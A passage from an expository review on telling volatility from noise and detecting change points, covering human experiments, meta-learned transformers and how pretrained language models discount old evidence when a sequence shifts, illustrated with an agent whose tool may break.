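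Their full model, which estimates both quantities, also accounts for two results from animal experiments that had seemed to conflict. Extra unpredictability sped up learning in one experiment and slowed it in the other. In the first, rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock. After the shock was unexpectedly omitted a few times, they learned faster when its strength changed. In the second, animals that had been rewarded after only half of the signals were slower to give up when the rewards stopped. According to the model, a sudden break in a stable pattern suggests volatility, while steady irregularity suggests stochasticity. An agent should likewise need more failures to conclude that a tool has stopped working if the tool was always unreliable.

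The same distinction affects whether an agent should retest a tool it has abandoned. Many standard exploration methods favour options the agent is uncertain about, whatever the source of the uncertainty. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, proves that for an option whose value drifts, the worth of the information gained by trying it never decreases with volatility and never increases with stochasticity. If tools often break and recover, a test call could reveal that the abandoned tool is working again, but one call provides little information if results are very noisy.

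Greater stochasticity can't make observations more valuable, because an agent with clean observations could always add random noise to them and then follow any strategy available to an agent with noisy ones. The proof covers only the value of each option considered on its own, and finding the best policy for choosing among several drifting options is intractable in general. In Piray's simulations, agents that couldn't detect stochasticity explored too much when observations were least informative, and agents that couldn't detect volatility explored too little when the environment was changing fastest.

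### Why one large error is not enough

When a process jumps rather than drifts, the learning rate should depend on the size of the error. Nassar and other researchers proposed a simplified Bayesian model of this in 2010, for a task in which people predict numbers between 0 and 300. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives its learning rate as

α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ,

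where Ω is the probability that a change has just occurred and τ is the learner's relative uncertainty about the current average. When Ω is close to 1, the learner drops its old estimate and adopts the new observation.

If changes occur at one step in ten and observations scatter with a standard deviation of 10, an observation that misses the prediction by 40 gives a probability of change, Ω, of 0.97. If the standard deviation is 20, the same miss gives only 0.12. A learner that misjudges the scatter by a factor of two will therefore either discard a sound estimate or keep an outdated one.

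This model assumes no outliers. Suppose instead that one call in 100 is an outlier, that one in 100 begins a lasting shift, and that both produce response times spread evenly over the same wide range. A single ninety-second call is then equally likely to be either. An even longer call would be no more informative, since outliers and shifts are equally likely to produce extreme values. After one large error, the agent's belief therefore depends on how common it thinks each cause is, and only later observations can correct that belief.

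*Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (Shinohara, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning rule that waits for another observation before settling how to respond to a large error. After the error, the method prepares to reduce its confidence in both its belief about the current state and the observations, by the same factor. It then keeps or cancels that adjustment depending on how surprising the next observation is. In simulations that mixed outliers with lasting changes, no tested setting of three simpler methods did better at both following changes and staying steady after outliers. A model with privileged information about the task followed changes faster but was less steady after outliers.

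An agent has an advantage over these learners because it can often get another observation immediately by repeating the call. It should usually do so when a retry is easy and harmless and a wrong conclusion would cause serious problems.

### How well do people do it?

In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007) tested whether people learn faster when an environment is volatile. Eighteen participants repeatedly chose between blue and green, one of which was correct on each trial. In the stable phase, which lasted 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In the volatile phase, which lasted 170 trials, the favoured colour was correct 80% of the time and switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the volatile phase first.

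Participants gave new outcomes more weight in the volatile phase (t(17) = 2.91, p < 0.005), and their average learning rates were within one standard error of an ideal Bayesian learner's. Without fitted learning rates, the ideal learner predicted 87% of individual choices, slightly more than the 85% or 86% predicted by models whose learning rates Behrens and colleagues had fitted to each participant. But the experiment varied only volatility. As Piray and Daw point out, a learner that treated all unpredictability as volatility would also have learned faster in the volatile phase.

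In the number-prediction studies that Nassar and co-workers began in 2010, the average of the numbers occasionally jumped, and the amount of noise differed between blocks of trials. Participants gave each new number less weight in the noisier blocks, as they should.

In the 2019 cannon experiment by Nassar and colleagues, people's response to surprise depended heavily on whether outliers were possible. Across the 39 participants analyzed, surprise had no consistent overall effect on how far people moved the shield in response to an error (regression coefficient 0.03, p = 0.43). But its effect differed greatly between blocks with jumps and blocks with strays (0.71, p < 0.001). If the experiment had included only blocks with jumps, someone who moved the shield toward every surprising shot would have looked well calibrated.

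Averages also hide people who respond in the wrong direction. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, had 2,532 people catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird, and varied the bird's movement and the wind independently. As a group, participants learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when the wind was stronger. But 349 of them learned faster when the wind was stronger, and 315 learned slower when the bird moved more. Piray and Daw had predicted both reversals using simulations. Only 526 participants showed clear responses in the right direction to both wind and movement. The criteria were strict, and more than half of the participants fitted none of the three groups.

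People in these experiments had to work out the noise and the rate of change for themselves. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) told participants both, but they still didn't make full use of this information. As in the later urn experiment by Wang and colleagues, the draws could switch at any point from a mostly red urn to a mostly blue one. The urns were split 60 to 40, 75 to 25 or 90 to 10, and the hazard rate, which stayed on screen, ranged from about 2% to 20%.

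In the first study, 40 people estimated the probability of a switch after each ball. They reacted too little in 11 of the 12 conditions. When switches were common and the urns very different, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimate by 23 percentage points but raised it by only 12. When switches were rare and the urns similar, the estimate should have risen by 6 points but rose by 2. Massey and Wu count the larger shortfall, in the unstable and precise setting, as the greater underreaction, although people fell slightly further short proportionally in the stable and noisy one.

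The second study gives cleaner evidence because Massey and Wu chose sequences for which the correct final probability was about the same in every setting. The 32 students who judged them tended to give estimates that were too high when switches were rare and the balls uninformative, and too low when switches were common and the balls informative. For 29 of the 32, most comparisons between settings went in that direction. Massey and Wu call this "system neglect", meaning that people respond mainly to the balls they see and too little to the process that produced them.

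In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They changed their predictions 42% more often than an ideal player would have. In the most stable and noisy setting, they first predicted blue when the probability of a switch was on average only 0.11, while in the most unstable and precise setting they waited until it averaged 0.90. The second figure somewhat exaggerates their slowness, because a single blue ball in that setting raises the probability from about 0.2 to about 0.75, so even an ideal player would have changed its prediction at a probability well above one half.

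So the same people mistook noise for change in some settings and kept believing in an old regime after it had ended in others. Practice helped only a little. In the first study, participants learned after every trial whether and when the urn had switched, but their neglect of the hazard rate and the urns' composition shrank only early in the session and persisted to the end.

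## Can a transformer learn to track changes from its context?

Bayesian change detection needs a hazard rate and a description of how each regime behaves, and an agent with a new tool usually has neither. A neural network might learn both from examples. To test this, researchers have trained small networks from scratch on artificial sequences, without telling the networks when the sequences change. The researchers wrote the programs that generate the sequences, so they can often calculate the best possible prediction at each step and measure how far the network falls short.

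Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer passes a sequence through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads gather information for each position from earlier positions, and a small network then processes the result at each position.

### Why prediction training leads to Bayesian inference

Suppose we simulate millions of records of the address tool, which starts healthy and breaks with a hazard rate of 1 in 100. When it breaks, its failure rate rises from 10% to 50%. A network reads each record one call at a time and predicts the probability that the next call will fail. Its log loss on each call is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average loss.

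In about 35% of the records that open with three failures, the fourth call fails too. The first three results are the same in all of these records, so the network has to give the same forecast for each, and the loss is lowest if that forecast is 35%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure for a hazard rate of 1 in 100. The network doesn't need the hazard rate as an input, because the rate determines how often each continuation appears in the training records.

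The same reasoning applies to every possible history. Call each combination of change points and failure rates a task τ, and let ψ(τ) be the probability that the simulator picks it. The training sequences x then follow the mixture

ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) τ(x),

where the sum runs over all tasks and τ(x) is the probability that task τ produces x. A network that assigns probability ρ(x) to each sequence has an average loss that exceeds the mixture's by

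E[log ξ(x) / ρ(x)] = D(ξ‖ρ).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, and it is zero only if ρ equals ξ. The best predictor is therefore the mixture, which weights each task's forecast by the task's probability given the observations so far. If the tasks differ in when they change, the mixture averages over possible change points, as Adams and MacKay's method does.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument in general form, describing the training as a way to turn a hard problem of probabilistic inference into a regression problem. Training adjusts the network's weights slowly across many tasks, and the trained network then adapts to each new task without changing them. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

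The argument shows which predictor is best, but a real network may not learn it. Some setting of the weights has to reproduce the mixture, at least approximately, and training has to find that setting. The network also needs access to its earlier observations, since the right forecast depends on them.

### Coin flips with hidden changes

In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) tested whether real networks achieve this. In an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, the software reset the network's memory at each change, so the network never had to detect one itself. In the 2023 study, the networks received no signal when a change occurred. Each sequence consisted of 256 zeros and ones. The probability of a one stayed fixed between changes, and the simulator drew a new probability at each change.

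They chose two ways of placing the changes for which an exact Bayesian answer is known:

- Partition Tree Weighting, or PTW, puts a change at the midpoint of the sequence with probability one half, then treats each resulting half in the same way, and so on. Half the sequences have no change at all, but the average is four. *Partition Tree Weighting* (2012) introduced the method as a fast way to average over many possible divisions of a sequence, with a strong bias towards long stable stretches.
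- LIN allows a change anywhere but makes it less likely the longer a regime has lasted. After ten observations in a regime, the chance of a change is 5%, and after 100 it is 0.5%. The exact calculation averages over every possible division, and its running time grows with the square of the sequence length.

A third benchmark, the oracle, is given the time of each change as it happens and restarts its count of zeros and ones. It shows how well a predictor could do if detection were instant and perfect.

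Genewein and colleagues trained transformers and four kinds of recurrent network, which keep a memory that they update after each observation. They scored each network by its regret, the extra log loss compared with a predictor that always uses the true probability. They trained each design ten times from different random starting weights and tested each trained network on 10,000 sequences.

On LIN sequences, every network from every run matched the exact Bayesian method almost perfectly. On PTW sequences, the best run of each design came close to the optimum, though the simplest recurrent network had slightly higher regret. For regimes of random length, where no exact answer was available, networks trained on such data did better than LIN.

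In another condition, changes came at fixed intervals, and the networks matched the oracle, which no detector can do from the data alone. They had learned the schedule and could predict each change before any evidence of it appeared. A low error after a change therefore doesn't prove that a network detected it.

Sequences of zeros and ones are a hard test because each observation carries so little information. Genewein and colleagues point out that a change is often easier to spot in richer data. A single frame of a video game may be enough to tell which game is running. For an agent that reads error messages, the difficulty is somewhere in between.

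### How a transformer could do the calculation

A network's outputs can match the Bayesian answer without showing how the network computes it. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows one way a transformer could compute that answer, by specifying what each layer does.

Their task is to predict a number y from a list of d numbers x. A fixed set of weights relates the two until the change point n\*, and a different set does so afterwards:

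y_i = w₁ · x_i + noise, for i ≤ n\*

y_i = w₂ · x_i + noise, for i > n\*.

The transformer sees the earlier pairs and the next x, and has to predict its y. If it knew the change point, it could fit a regression to the later pairs alone. Since it doesn't, the best forecast is an average over the candidate change points k:

ŷ_t = Σ α_k(t) m_k(t).

Here m_k(t) is the forecast from a regression on the pairs after k, and α_k(t) is the probability that the change happened at k, given everything observed so far.

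The construction needs four layers:

1. In the first layer, an attention head gives equal weight to all earlier positions, which produces the average of x times y and of the other products that a regression needs. Multiplying by the position number turns the averages into running totals.
2. In the second layer, a separate head for each candidate k looks up the running totals at position k. Subtracting them from the latest totals leaves the totals for the pairs after k.
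3. The third and fourth layers use these totals to compute each candidate's forecast and probability, and then take the weighted average.

The subtraction in the second layer is the key step, and it also works for the address tool. If the tool had failed 10 times by call 100 and 13 times by call 103, it failed on each of the last three calls. The transformer can evaluate every possible change point this way without rereading the record for each one.

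The number of heads in the second layer grows with the number of candidate change points. If the change could have come after any pair from the 10th to the 20th, there are 11 candidates, and the layer needs 12 heads, one for each candidate and one for the latest totals. With no restriction on when the change came, there would be 29 candidates by the 30th pair. If the transformer receives the exact change point, one head is enough. The number of layers is the same in all these cases.

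One step of the proof needs a small repair. It scores each candidate only on the pairs after the supposed change, but the earlier pairs don't cancel out, because each candidate implies a different set of pairs for the old weights to fit. The missing term can be computed from totals the second layer has already looked up.

The proof has other limits, some of which Dudley and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only a single change and linear relationships, and it shows that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. It also assumes that the record contains a change, so it addresses how to locate a change but not how to tell whether one has happened.

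### What happens around the change

Dudley and colleagues then trained transformers on sequences of 30 pairs to see whether they would reach the same answer on their own. During training, the change came after a random pair between the 10th and the 20th. In the test, it always came after the 12th. They compared four versions of the model, which received different information about the change:

| Information about the change | First prediction after the change | Recovery |
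|---|---|---|
| None | Very large error | Several more pairs |
| The range of possible positions | Very large error | Several more pairs |
| Exact position, once it has passed | Very large error | Complete after one pair |
| Exact position, from the start | Moderate error | No outdated rule to unlearn |

The large errors, almost ten times the baseline level, came from applying the old rule to the first pair under the new one. No model could avoid them without warning of the change. The model with advance information about the change's position stopped using the old rule in time, but it had no data on the new rule and had to make a neutral guess.

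On average over 5,000 test sequences, the model given only the range closely matched the exact Bayesian average, and the model given the position closely matched a regression fitted only to the current regime. Results were similar in a harder task, predicting the next state of a moving system whose dynamics changed partway through.

The models without exact information were also less accurate before the change, because they had to allow for the possibility that it had already happened. By the 11th pair, there is a 1 in 11 chance that it has. The new weights could be anything, and their average is zero, so the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the old rule's prediction multiplied by 10/11. If no change has happened, that forecast is about 9% too small. A model with exact information doesn't need to shrink its prediction before the change. Similarly, an agent that allows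 for the possibility that its tool has broken will make slightly worse forecasts while the tool still works.

In another variation, the new weights were nearly the negative of the old ones, so the old data were still useful if the model reversed their sign. The transformer that was given the change point learned to do this, and it matched a Bayesian method designed for that relationship. A trained transformer can therefore adapt old evidence as well as discard it, which would help an agent whose updated tool still resembles the previous version.

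These results depend on the narrow training range. Every training change fell between the 10th and 20th pairs, so the model that received no information could still learn the range. Dudley and colleagues note that this made it equivalent to the model that was given the range, and the two recovered at similar speeds. Every sequence also contained exactly one change, so the models could learn that a change was certain to come. The experiment shows how quickly a transformer can adapt to an expected change, but it has no unchanged sequences on which to count false alarms.

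### Telling a forecasting model about a scheduled change

The dates of some changes are known in advance. Dudley and colleagues tested whether providing these dates helps an existing forecasting model, trained on other data, without retraining it. They took records of infectious diseases in Thailand from 1980 to 2021 and extracted windows of 30 time steps around changes in government policy. The model received other windows as examples and then forecast the next three values in a new one. Adding the distance to the policy change as an extra input cut the average error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change, which were the most affected. The advantage faded after the change, as the new pattern appeared in the model's input. Every version of the model also received an indicator of whether the policy was expected to push cases up or down.

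In the other test, the model predicted the next day's value of the US federal funds rate and the S&P 500 share index, although the paper calls this volatility forecasting. The extra input, the number of business days to or from the nearest Federal Reserve interest-rate announcement, reduced the error on both series.

Both tests show that announcing a change helps, but neither measures whether a transformer can detect an unannounced one. An agent would get similar help if its harness added a tool's maintenance schedule to the context.

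### Forgetting at a learned or fixed rate

Gradual drift needs a different calculation, because there is no single change point to find. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, studied it in a simplified relative of the transformer that uses gated linear attention. This mechanism keeps a running summary S of the context and updates it at each step:

S_i = λ S_{i−1} + new information from step i.

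λ is a discount factor, so older inputs fade at a fixed rate, as in a running average. Ordinary linear attention corresponds to λ = 1, where nothing fades. Qin and colleagues studied regression tasks whose weights drift slightly at every step. They proved that, under suitable conditions, training a one-layer model leads to the best model weights for a given λ. The best λ was below 1 in both their approximations and their experiments. Models with several layers did better, possibly because different layers can track changes at different speeds.

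The one-layer model also had lower errors than two classical adaptive filters. However, Qin and colleagues gave each filter one setting for all rates of drift but chose the best λ for their model at each rate, which favours their model. They also replaced the attention in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and had it classify the sentiment of sentences after seeing labelled examples. The version with λ = 0.9 was more accurate than the version without forgetting. Qin and colleagues attribute this to non-stationarity in real data, but the meaning of "positive" and "negative" doesn't change partway through the examples, so the result is weak evidence about tracking change.

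In these experiments, the researchers set λ to a constant. A learner that faces both stable and volatile environments has to adjust how fast it forgets, and a recurrent network had learned to do that a decade earlier. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small network to choose repeatedly between two options. One paid off with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. In some episodes of 100 choices, p changed often, and in others it changed rarely. The network received no label for the type of episode and could infer it only from its rewards.

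With its weights frozen after training, the network earned more than three standard methods, including a learner with the best single fixed learning rate. Wang and colleagues then fitted learning rates to the network's choices, much as Behrens and colleagues had done with people. The fitted rates were higher in the volatile episodes. As a check, they ran the same analysis on the fixed-rate learner and correctly found no difference. But like the experiment by Behrens and colleagues, this one varied only volatility, so it can't show whether the network distinguished volatility from stochasticity.

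Transformers can in principle act well in changing environments too. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Ito and Imaizumi, 2025) proves that a transformer can imitate an algorithm that uses only recent data and restarts when a test detects a change. The transformer's total loss compared with always choosing the best current action grows roughly as √(JT), where T is the number of rounds and J is the number of regimes. This is the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. For the guarantee to hold, the number of training sequences must grow faster than the cube of T, which means billions of sequences for 1,000 rounds.

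In practice, far less was enough for good results. Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style transformer on 100,000 examples for each of four speeds at which rewards rose and fell. It matched or beat the specialised algorithms at two new speeds, one between the training speeds and the other only 25% above the fastest. The rewards also followed a regular wave, which is easier to anticipate than an irregular change.

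### When the test differs from the training

Genewein and colleagues tested their networks on kinds of change that were absent from training. Networks trained on PTW sequences did slightly better than the exact PTW method on sequences with random regime lengths, which violate that method's assumptions. The networks that had matched PTW best on its own data tended to be the least robust. A network that learns the Bayesian answer for its training data more closely also repeats more of that answer's mistakes on other data. Networks trained on LIN sequences stayed close to the exact LIN method.

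Longer sequences caused similar problems. The networks had trained on sequences of 256 observations, and all did worse relative to PTW on sequences of up to 4,096, although the two designs built on the LSTM, a widely used type of recurrent network, declined least. When a recurrent network received 512 observations from a single regime, its predictions were worst around step 128, because changes had been most common there in training and it predicted one that did not occur. On a similar sequence, the transformer predicted poorly from step 256 onwards, where its training sequences had ended.

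Training without any changes has the opposite effect. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences that each followed one linear or quadratic rule, then tested them on sequences that switched rules partway through. The more examples of the old rule a model had seen, the worse it predicted under the new one. More examples of the new rule helped, but by less each time.

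How far the models recovered depended on the order in which they had learned the two kinds of rule during training. Models that had practised them in random order recovered least, and after many examples of the old rule, more examples of the new one barely helped. Models that had learned linear rules first and quadratic rules second recovered fastest when the switch was to a quadratic rule, but did much worse when it was to a linear rule, apparently because they had partly forgotten the linear rules.

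These transformers had the same general design as those of Dudley and colleagues, but the most obvious difference is in the training data. If the rule never changes within a training sequence, the best strategy is to treat every example as evidence about a single rule, so training rewards the same reliance on old evidence that causes errors after a switch. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of including changes in training, but we would expect a difference in this direction from the meta-learning argument.

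Training on a few examples of a change may not be enough. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a network whose average loss is within a small amount η of the ideal. Its extra prediction error is also about η when averaged over the training distribution, but it can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor, in an environment that makes up a fraction w of training. Suppose η is 0.01 and one training sequence in 10,000 involves a tool that breaks silently. The extra error on such sequences, added up over all predictions, could then be around 100, while the ideal predictor's own error would be around 13 at most, again up to constant factors. This is a worst case, and a real network may do much better, but an excellent average loss doesn't rule out very poor predictions after a rare kind of change.

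A transformer can therefore learn to track changes almost as well as the best possible method, if the changes in its training resemble those it later encounters. This doesn't establish that general-purpose language models do so. Genewein and colleagues observe that documents often switch topic without warning, which is a reason to expect some ability from models trained on them. But nobody knows what hazard rate a model learns from ordinary text, or whether that rate is suitable for detecting a failing tool.

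## How do pretrained language models respond when a stream of numbers shifts?

The simplest test of what a language model has learned about change from ordinary text is to show it a series of coin flips or numbers and record the probability it gives to each possible next item. The model has not been trained on the task and takes no actions, so its forecasts mainly show how it weighs old evidence against new.

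### Coin flips with a change in the middle

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) ran this test on open models with up to 12 billion weights. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Telling the models that the coin was biased did little to correct this. Base models, which have only been trained to predict text, gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% regardless of the bias given in the prompt. But showing the models three actual flips brought their forecasts much closer to the true bias. More flips helped further, although the match was still imperfect after 100. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

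The bias of those coins never changed. In another test, the coin came up heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. A Bayesian learner that assumed a constant bias would weigh every flip equally and end up expecting heads about half the time. The models adapted faster than that. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared them with a learner that keeps a count of heads and a count of tails, and multiplies both by a discount factor λ before adding each new flip:

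heads ← λ × heads + (1 if the flip was heads, otherwise 0)

tails ← λ × tails + (1 if the flip was tails, otherwise 0).

Its forecast is the share of heads in the two counts. After a few dozen flips, this is the same as a running average with a fixed learning rate of 1 − λ. The discount factors that best matched each model varied widely:

| Model | Base version | Version trained to follow instructions |
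|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| OLMoE, 7B | 0.33 | – |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | – |

The discounting is severe for most of these models, though Gupta and colleagues describe it as slight. With a discount factor of 0.31, the latest flip carries 69% of the weight, and a single tail cuts the forecast for heads from 75% to 23%. That forecast is almost exactly right if the coin has just changed. But a quarter of the flips were tails before the change too, so a learner like this repeatedly makes the same jump when nothing has changed. CUSUM, given both biases and allowed one false alarm per 1,000 flips, needs about 10 flips to detect this change. A model that reaches the new forecast in one or two flips does so because its memory is very short, not because it detects changes faster than CUSUM.

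### A jump halfway through 100 observations

In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) based their account of language models on this kind of forgetting. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B on sequences of 100 observations, with a change at the 51st. In one task, a six-sided die favoured one face before the change and another after it. In the other, the numbers had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mean then jumped to −2.

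Their comparison learner weakens its old belief before each update by raising every probability to the power λ and rescaling:

weakened belief(θ) ∝ [old belief(θ)]^λ.

If the learner assigns 90% to one hypothesis and 10% to the other, a λ of 0.5 weakens that to 75% and 25%. The learner then uses Bayes' rule as usual to update on the new observation. For each model and task, Zhang and colleagues searched for the λ that brought this learner's forecasts closest to the model's, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence summed over all 100 steps.

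The best λ was below 1 for every model on both tasks. It was reportedly lower in the instruction-tuned versions, so those versions discounted older data faster. Gupta and colleagues found the same for Gemma and Llama but the opposite for Mistral, so instruction tuning may not have a consistent effect.

Zhang and colleagues then split the error into the distance from the model's forecasts to those of its best-fitting learner and the distance from that learner's forecasts to the truth. The first distance was typically less than 13% of the total. They conclude that the models update in a principled way and that their errors come mainly from the limits of any learner with a fixed discount factor.

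The 13% figure is weak support for this. λ was chosen to make the model's part as small as possible. The other part is bound to be large because a learner with a fixed discount factor predicts badly just after a jump, which makes the model's share look small. Kullback-Leibler divergences also don't generally add up along a path, so the "total" isn't the actual distance between the model's forecasts and the truth.

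The bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues considered only one alternative, a learner that never forgets. Any learner that recovers from a jump will look forgetful by comparison. Suppose an ideal detector weighs every number in the current regime equally and discards the old regime one observation after the jump from 2 to −2. By a rough calculation, a discount factor of about 0.7 best matches this detector over the 100 observations. This method would therefore classify it as discounting heavily, even though it doesn't discount at all within a regime. Zhang and colleagues cite Adams and MacKay's change-point method but did not fit it to the models.

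Their analysis of one model's internal activity has a similar weakness. They recorded the activity at each of the 100 steps and used an algorithm to sort the steps into two groups. The groups matched the periods before and after the change almost perfectly. But the algorithm had to produce two groups, and a simple running average would also have separated the two periods, because its value is near 2 in one and near −2 in the other. They could have tested a sequence with no change to see how the algorithm would split it.

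The paper's claims about attention are also inconsistent. Its introduction says the quality of inference is decoupled from how much attention the model pays to past observations, but its results include a correlation of −0.85, in which more attention goes with forecasts closer to the best-fitting learner's. Gupta and colleagues found practically no correlation between attention and forecast quality in their coin task. The −0.85 comes from one model on one task, and both quantities may simply depend on position in the sequence, since early on the model has few past observations to attend to and its forecasts haven't settled. The abstract also mentions a simulated agent task and prompts that correct the models' starting beliefs, but the paper reports neither.

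### When the numbers jump from 300 to 700

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, looked at a model's whole forecast rather than a single discount factor. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a comma-separated list of whole numbers between 0 and 999. The model treats each number as a single token, the unit of text it reads and predicts, so the researchers could read off a probability for every possible next number. When the source of the numbers never changed, the forecasts came to match the true distribution after about 100 numbers.

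They then gave it 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, followed by numbers with a mean of 700 and the same spread. The mean of the forecast moved quickly to 700. Its spread widened after the jump and took about 300 tokens to return to the right value. (Commas are tokens too, so this could be as few as 150 numbers.)

Sarfati and colleagues interpret the wide spread as uncertainty about what the new numbers represent. It may be, but forgetting the old numbers would by itself also make the spread settle later than the mean. Suppose 5% of a running average's weight is still on the old numbers. The mean is then 680, close to the new value of 700, but the standard deviation of the weighted numbers is 133 rather than 100, because a few values near 300 are very far from the rest. The shape of the forecast would help to distinguish these explanations, since leftover old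 data should produce a small second hump near 300, while uncertainty about the new mean should widen the hump around 700. Taking 150 numbers to settle seems inefficient under either explanation, because a learner that started again from scratch would typically have the spread right to within about 10% after 50.

An appendix compares the model with an "ideal observer", and Llama adapts much faster. But this observer assumes that the source never changes, so after the jump it expects the overall average of everything it has seen:

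(300 × old numbers + 700 × new numbers) / all numbers.

After 100 new numbers, a learner that weighs all the numbers equally still estimates the mean at 336, and after 1,000 its estimate has only reached 500. Beating this learner shows that Llama doesn't weigh all the numbers equally, but neither does any learner with a discount factor below 1. A change-point detector would be far harder to beat. The jump is four standard deviations, the same relative size as in Zhang and colleagues' number task, and a detector given both distributions would usually detect it within one or two numbers.

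In another appendix, the source alternated between the low and high means for ten stretches of 1,000 numbers each. (The high source's standard deviation is 300 in the text but 100 in the figure caption.) Llama's response became faster and more direct as the switches accumulated. A fixed discount factor can't explain this, because a learner that forgets fast enough to adapt quickly to the first switch would have forgotten almost everything about it 1,000 numbers later, and would respond to later switches in the same way.

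So the model had learned something about the sequence as a whole. It may have come to expect more changes, in effect raising its estimate of the hazard rate. But the same two sources kept returning, so it may instead have found the earlier stretch that resembled the latest numbers and reused what followed. Switching to a mean the model hadn't seen would help separate these explanations, because a higher expected hazard rate should speed up the response to any new mean, while reusing an old stretch only helps with a familiar one.

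### Larger and newer models

All the models in these tests of a sudden jump were small, with 1 to 8 billion weights, and dated from 2023 or 2024. No published study seems to have run the same test on a leading model from 2026, though studies of larger and newer models cover parts of the question.

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models estimated quantities such as the position of a marker on a line or the ratio of two line lengths, and could see their recent trials. The researchers then fitted several kinds of learner to the answers. In one example, a Kalman filter fitted GPT-5 Mini's answers best.

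This suggests that recent trials can influence newer models as well, but it is weak evidence about whether they detect change. With constant noise, a Kalman filter is another form of fixed-rate forgetting. The researchers didn't fit a change-point detector, and no quantity made a sudden, lasting jump within a session. The evidence for trial-to-trial updating also fell sharply when the prompt stated the range of ten previous values. Ma and colleagues ran GPT-5 Mini at its lowest reasoning setting because they wanted answers without deliberation.

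A model's size affects its forecasts in ways that a discount factor doesn't capture. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights on coins of fixed bias. The smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' forecasts were often too close to 0% or 100%. A forgetful learner's forecasts, by contrast, fluctuate around the true bias. A discount factor fitted to a large model could therefore fail to separate forgetting from overconfidence.

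Reasoning may matter more than size. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they also closely approximated answers that have no exact formula. The truth stayed fixed in these tasks, but a model with these abilities could presumably write and run a change-point detector if asked to check a stream for changes. These results don't show whether it would think to do so while working on something else.

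The best evidence that pretrained language models do more than favour recent data comes from hidden Markov models, processes in which an unseen state switches at random and determines how likely each symbol is. A persistent hidden state is a regime, and a good forecaster has to track which regime is probably current. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, tested open language models on 234 such processes and found that their accuracy often approached the theoretical optimum. The models did best when the hidden state switched often, and took much longer to learn when it persisted. They may therefore still be relying on recent symbols, because when states switch quickly, the last few symbols predict the next one almost as well as the full history does. In a follow-up with 12 language models, Dai, Gao and colleagues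 (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found that no single method matched the models in every setting, and methods that use only recent symbols remained possible explanations.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were about as accurate as those of a rule that used only the last few symbols. Accuracy therefore couldn't show whether the model was tracking hidden states, so they examined the models' internal activity. Across six models and 40 processes, simple linear readouts of this activity recovered the correct probability of each hidden state with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. When the researchers overwrote that part of the activity with the values for an unrelated belief about the hidden states, the forecasts became much worse, so the models were using this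 information or something closely tied to it.

This is much stronger evidence than a fitted discount factor, but the conditions favored the model. Its forecasts took 5,000 to 10,000 symbols to settle, and the main measurements began after 15,000. By then, the model had seen each hidden state many times, whereas an agent whose tool breaks for the first time has no earlier breakdowns to compare it with.

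### How to tell recency from detection

A model that favours recent data will adapt after a change without judging that a change took place, and it will respond to noise in the same way. Just after a tool breaks, this makes an agent look alert. The difference between favouring recent data and recognising a change matters most while the tool is working, when the agent will overreact to noise.

Shuffling the data isn't enough to show whether a model is detecting changes or just favoring recent data. If a process never changes, the order of its observations carries no information, so an ideal forecaster that knows this gives the same forecast for any order. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that transformers often change their forecasts when the same examples appear in a different order. That could reflect a preference for recent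 data, but a change-point detector is also, correctly, sensitive to order.

A better experiment would use short sequences where the two kinds of learner disagree. Suppose a model has read 200 numbers averaging 300, with a standard deviation of 100. The table compares a running average that has a discount factor of 0.9 with a Bayesian detector that knows the standard deviation, expects a change once in 100 numbers, and treats every new mean from 0 to 999 as equally likely.

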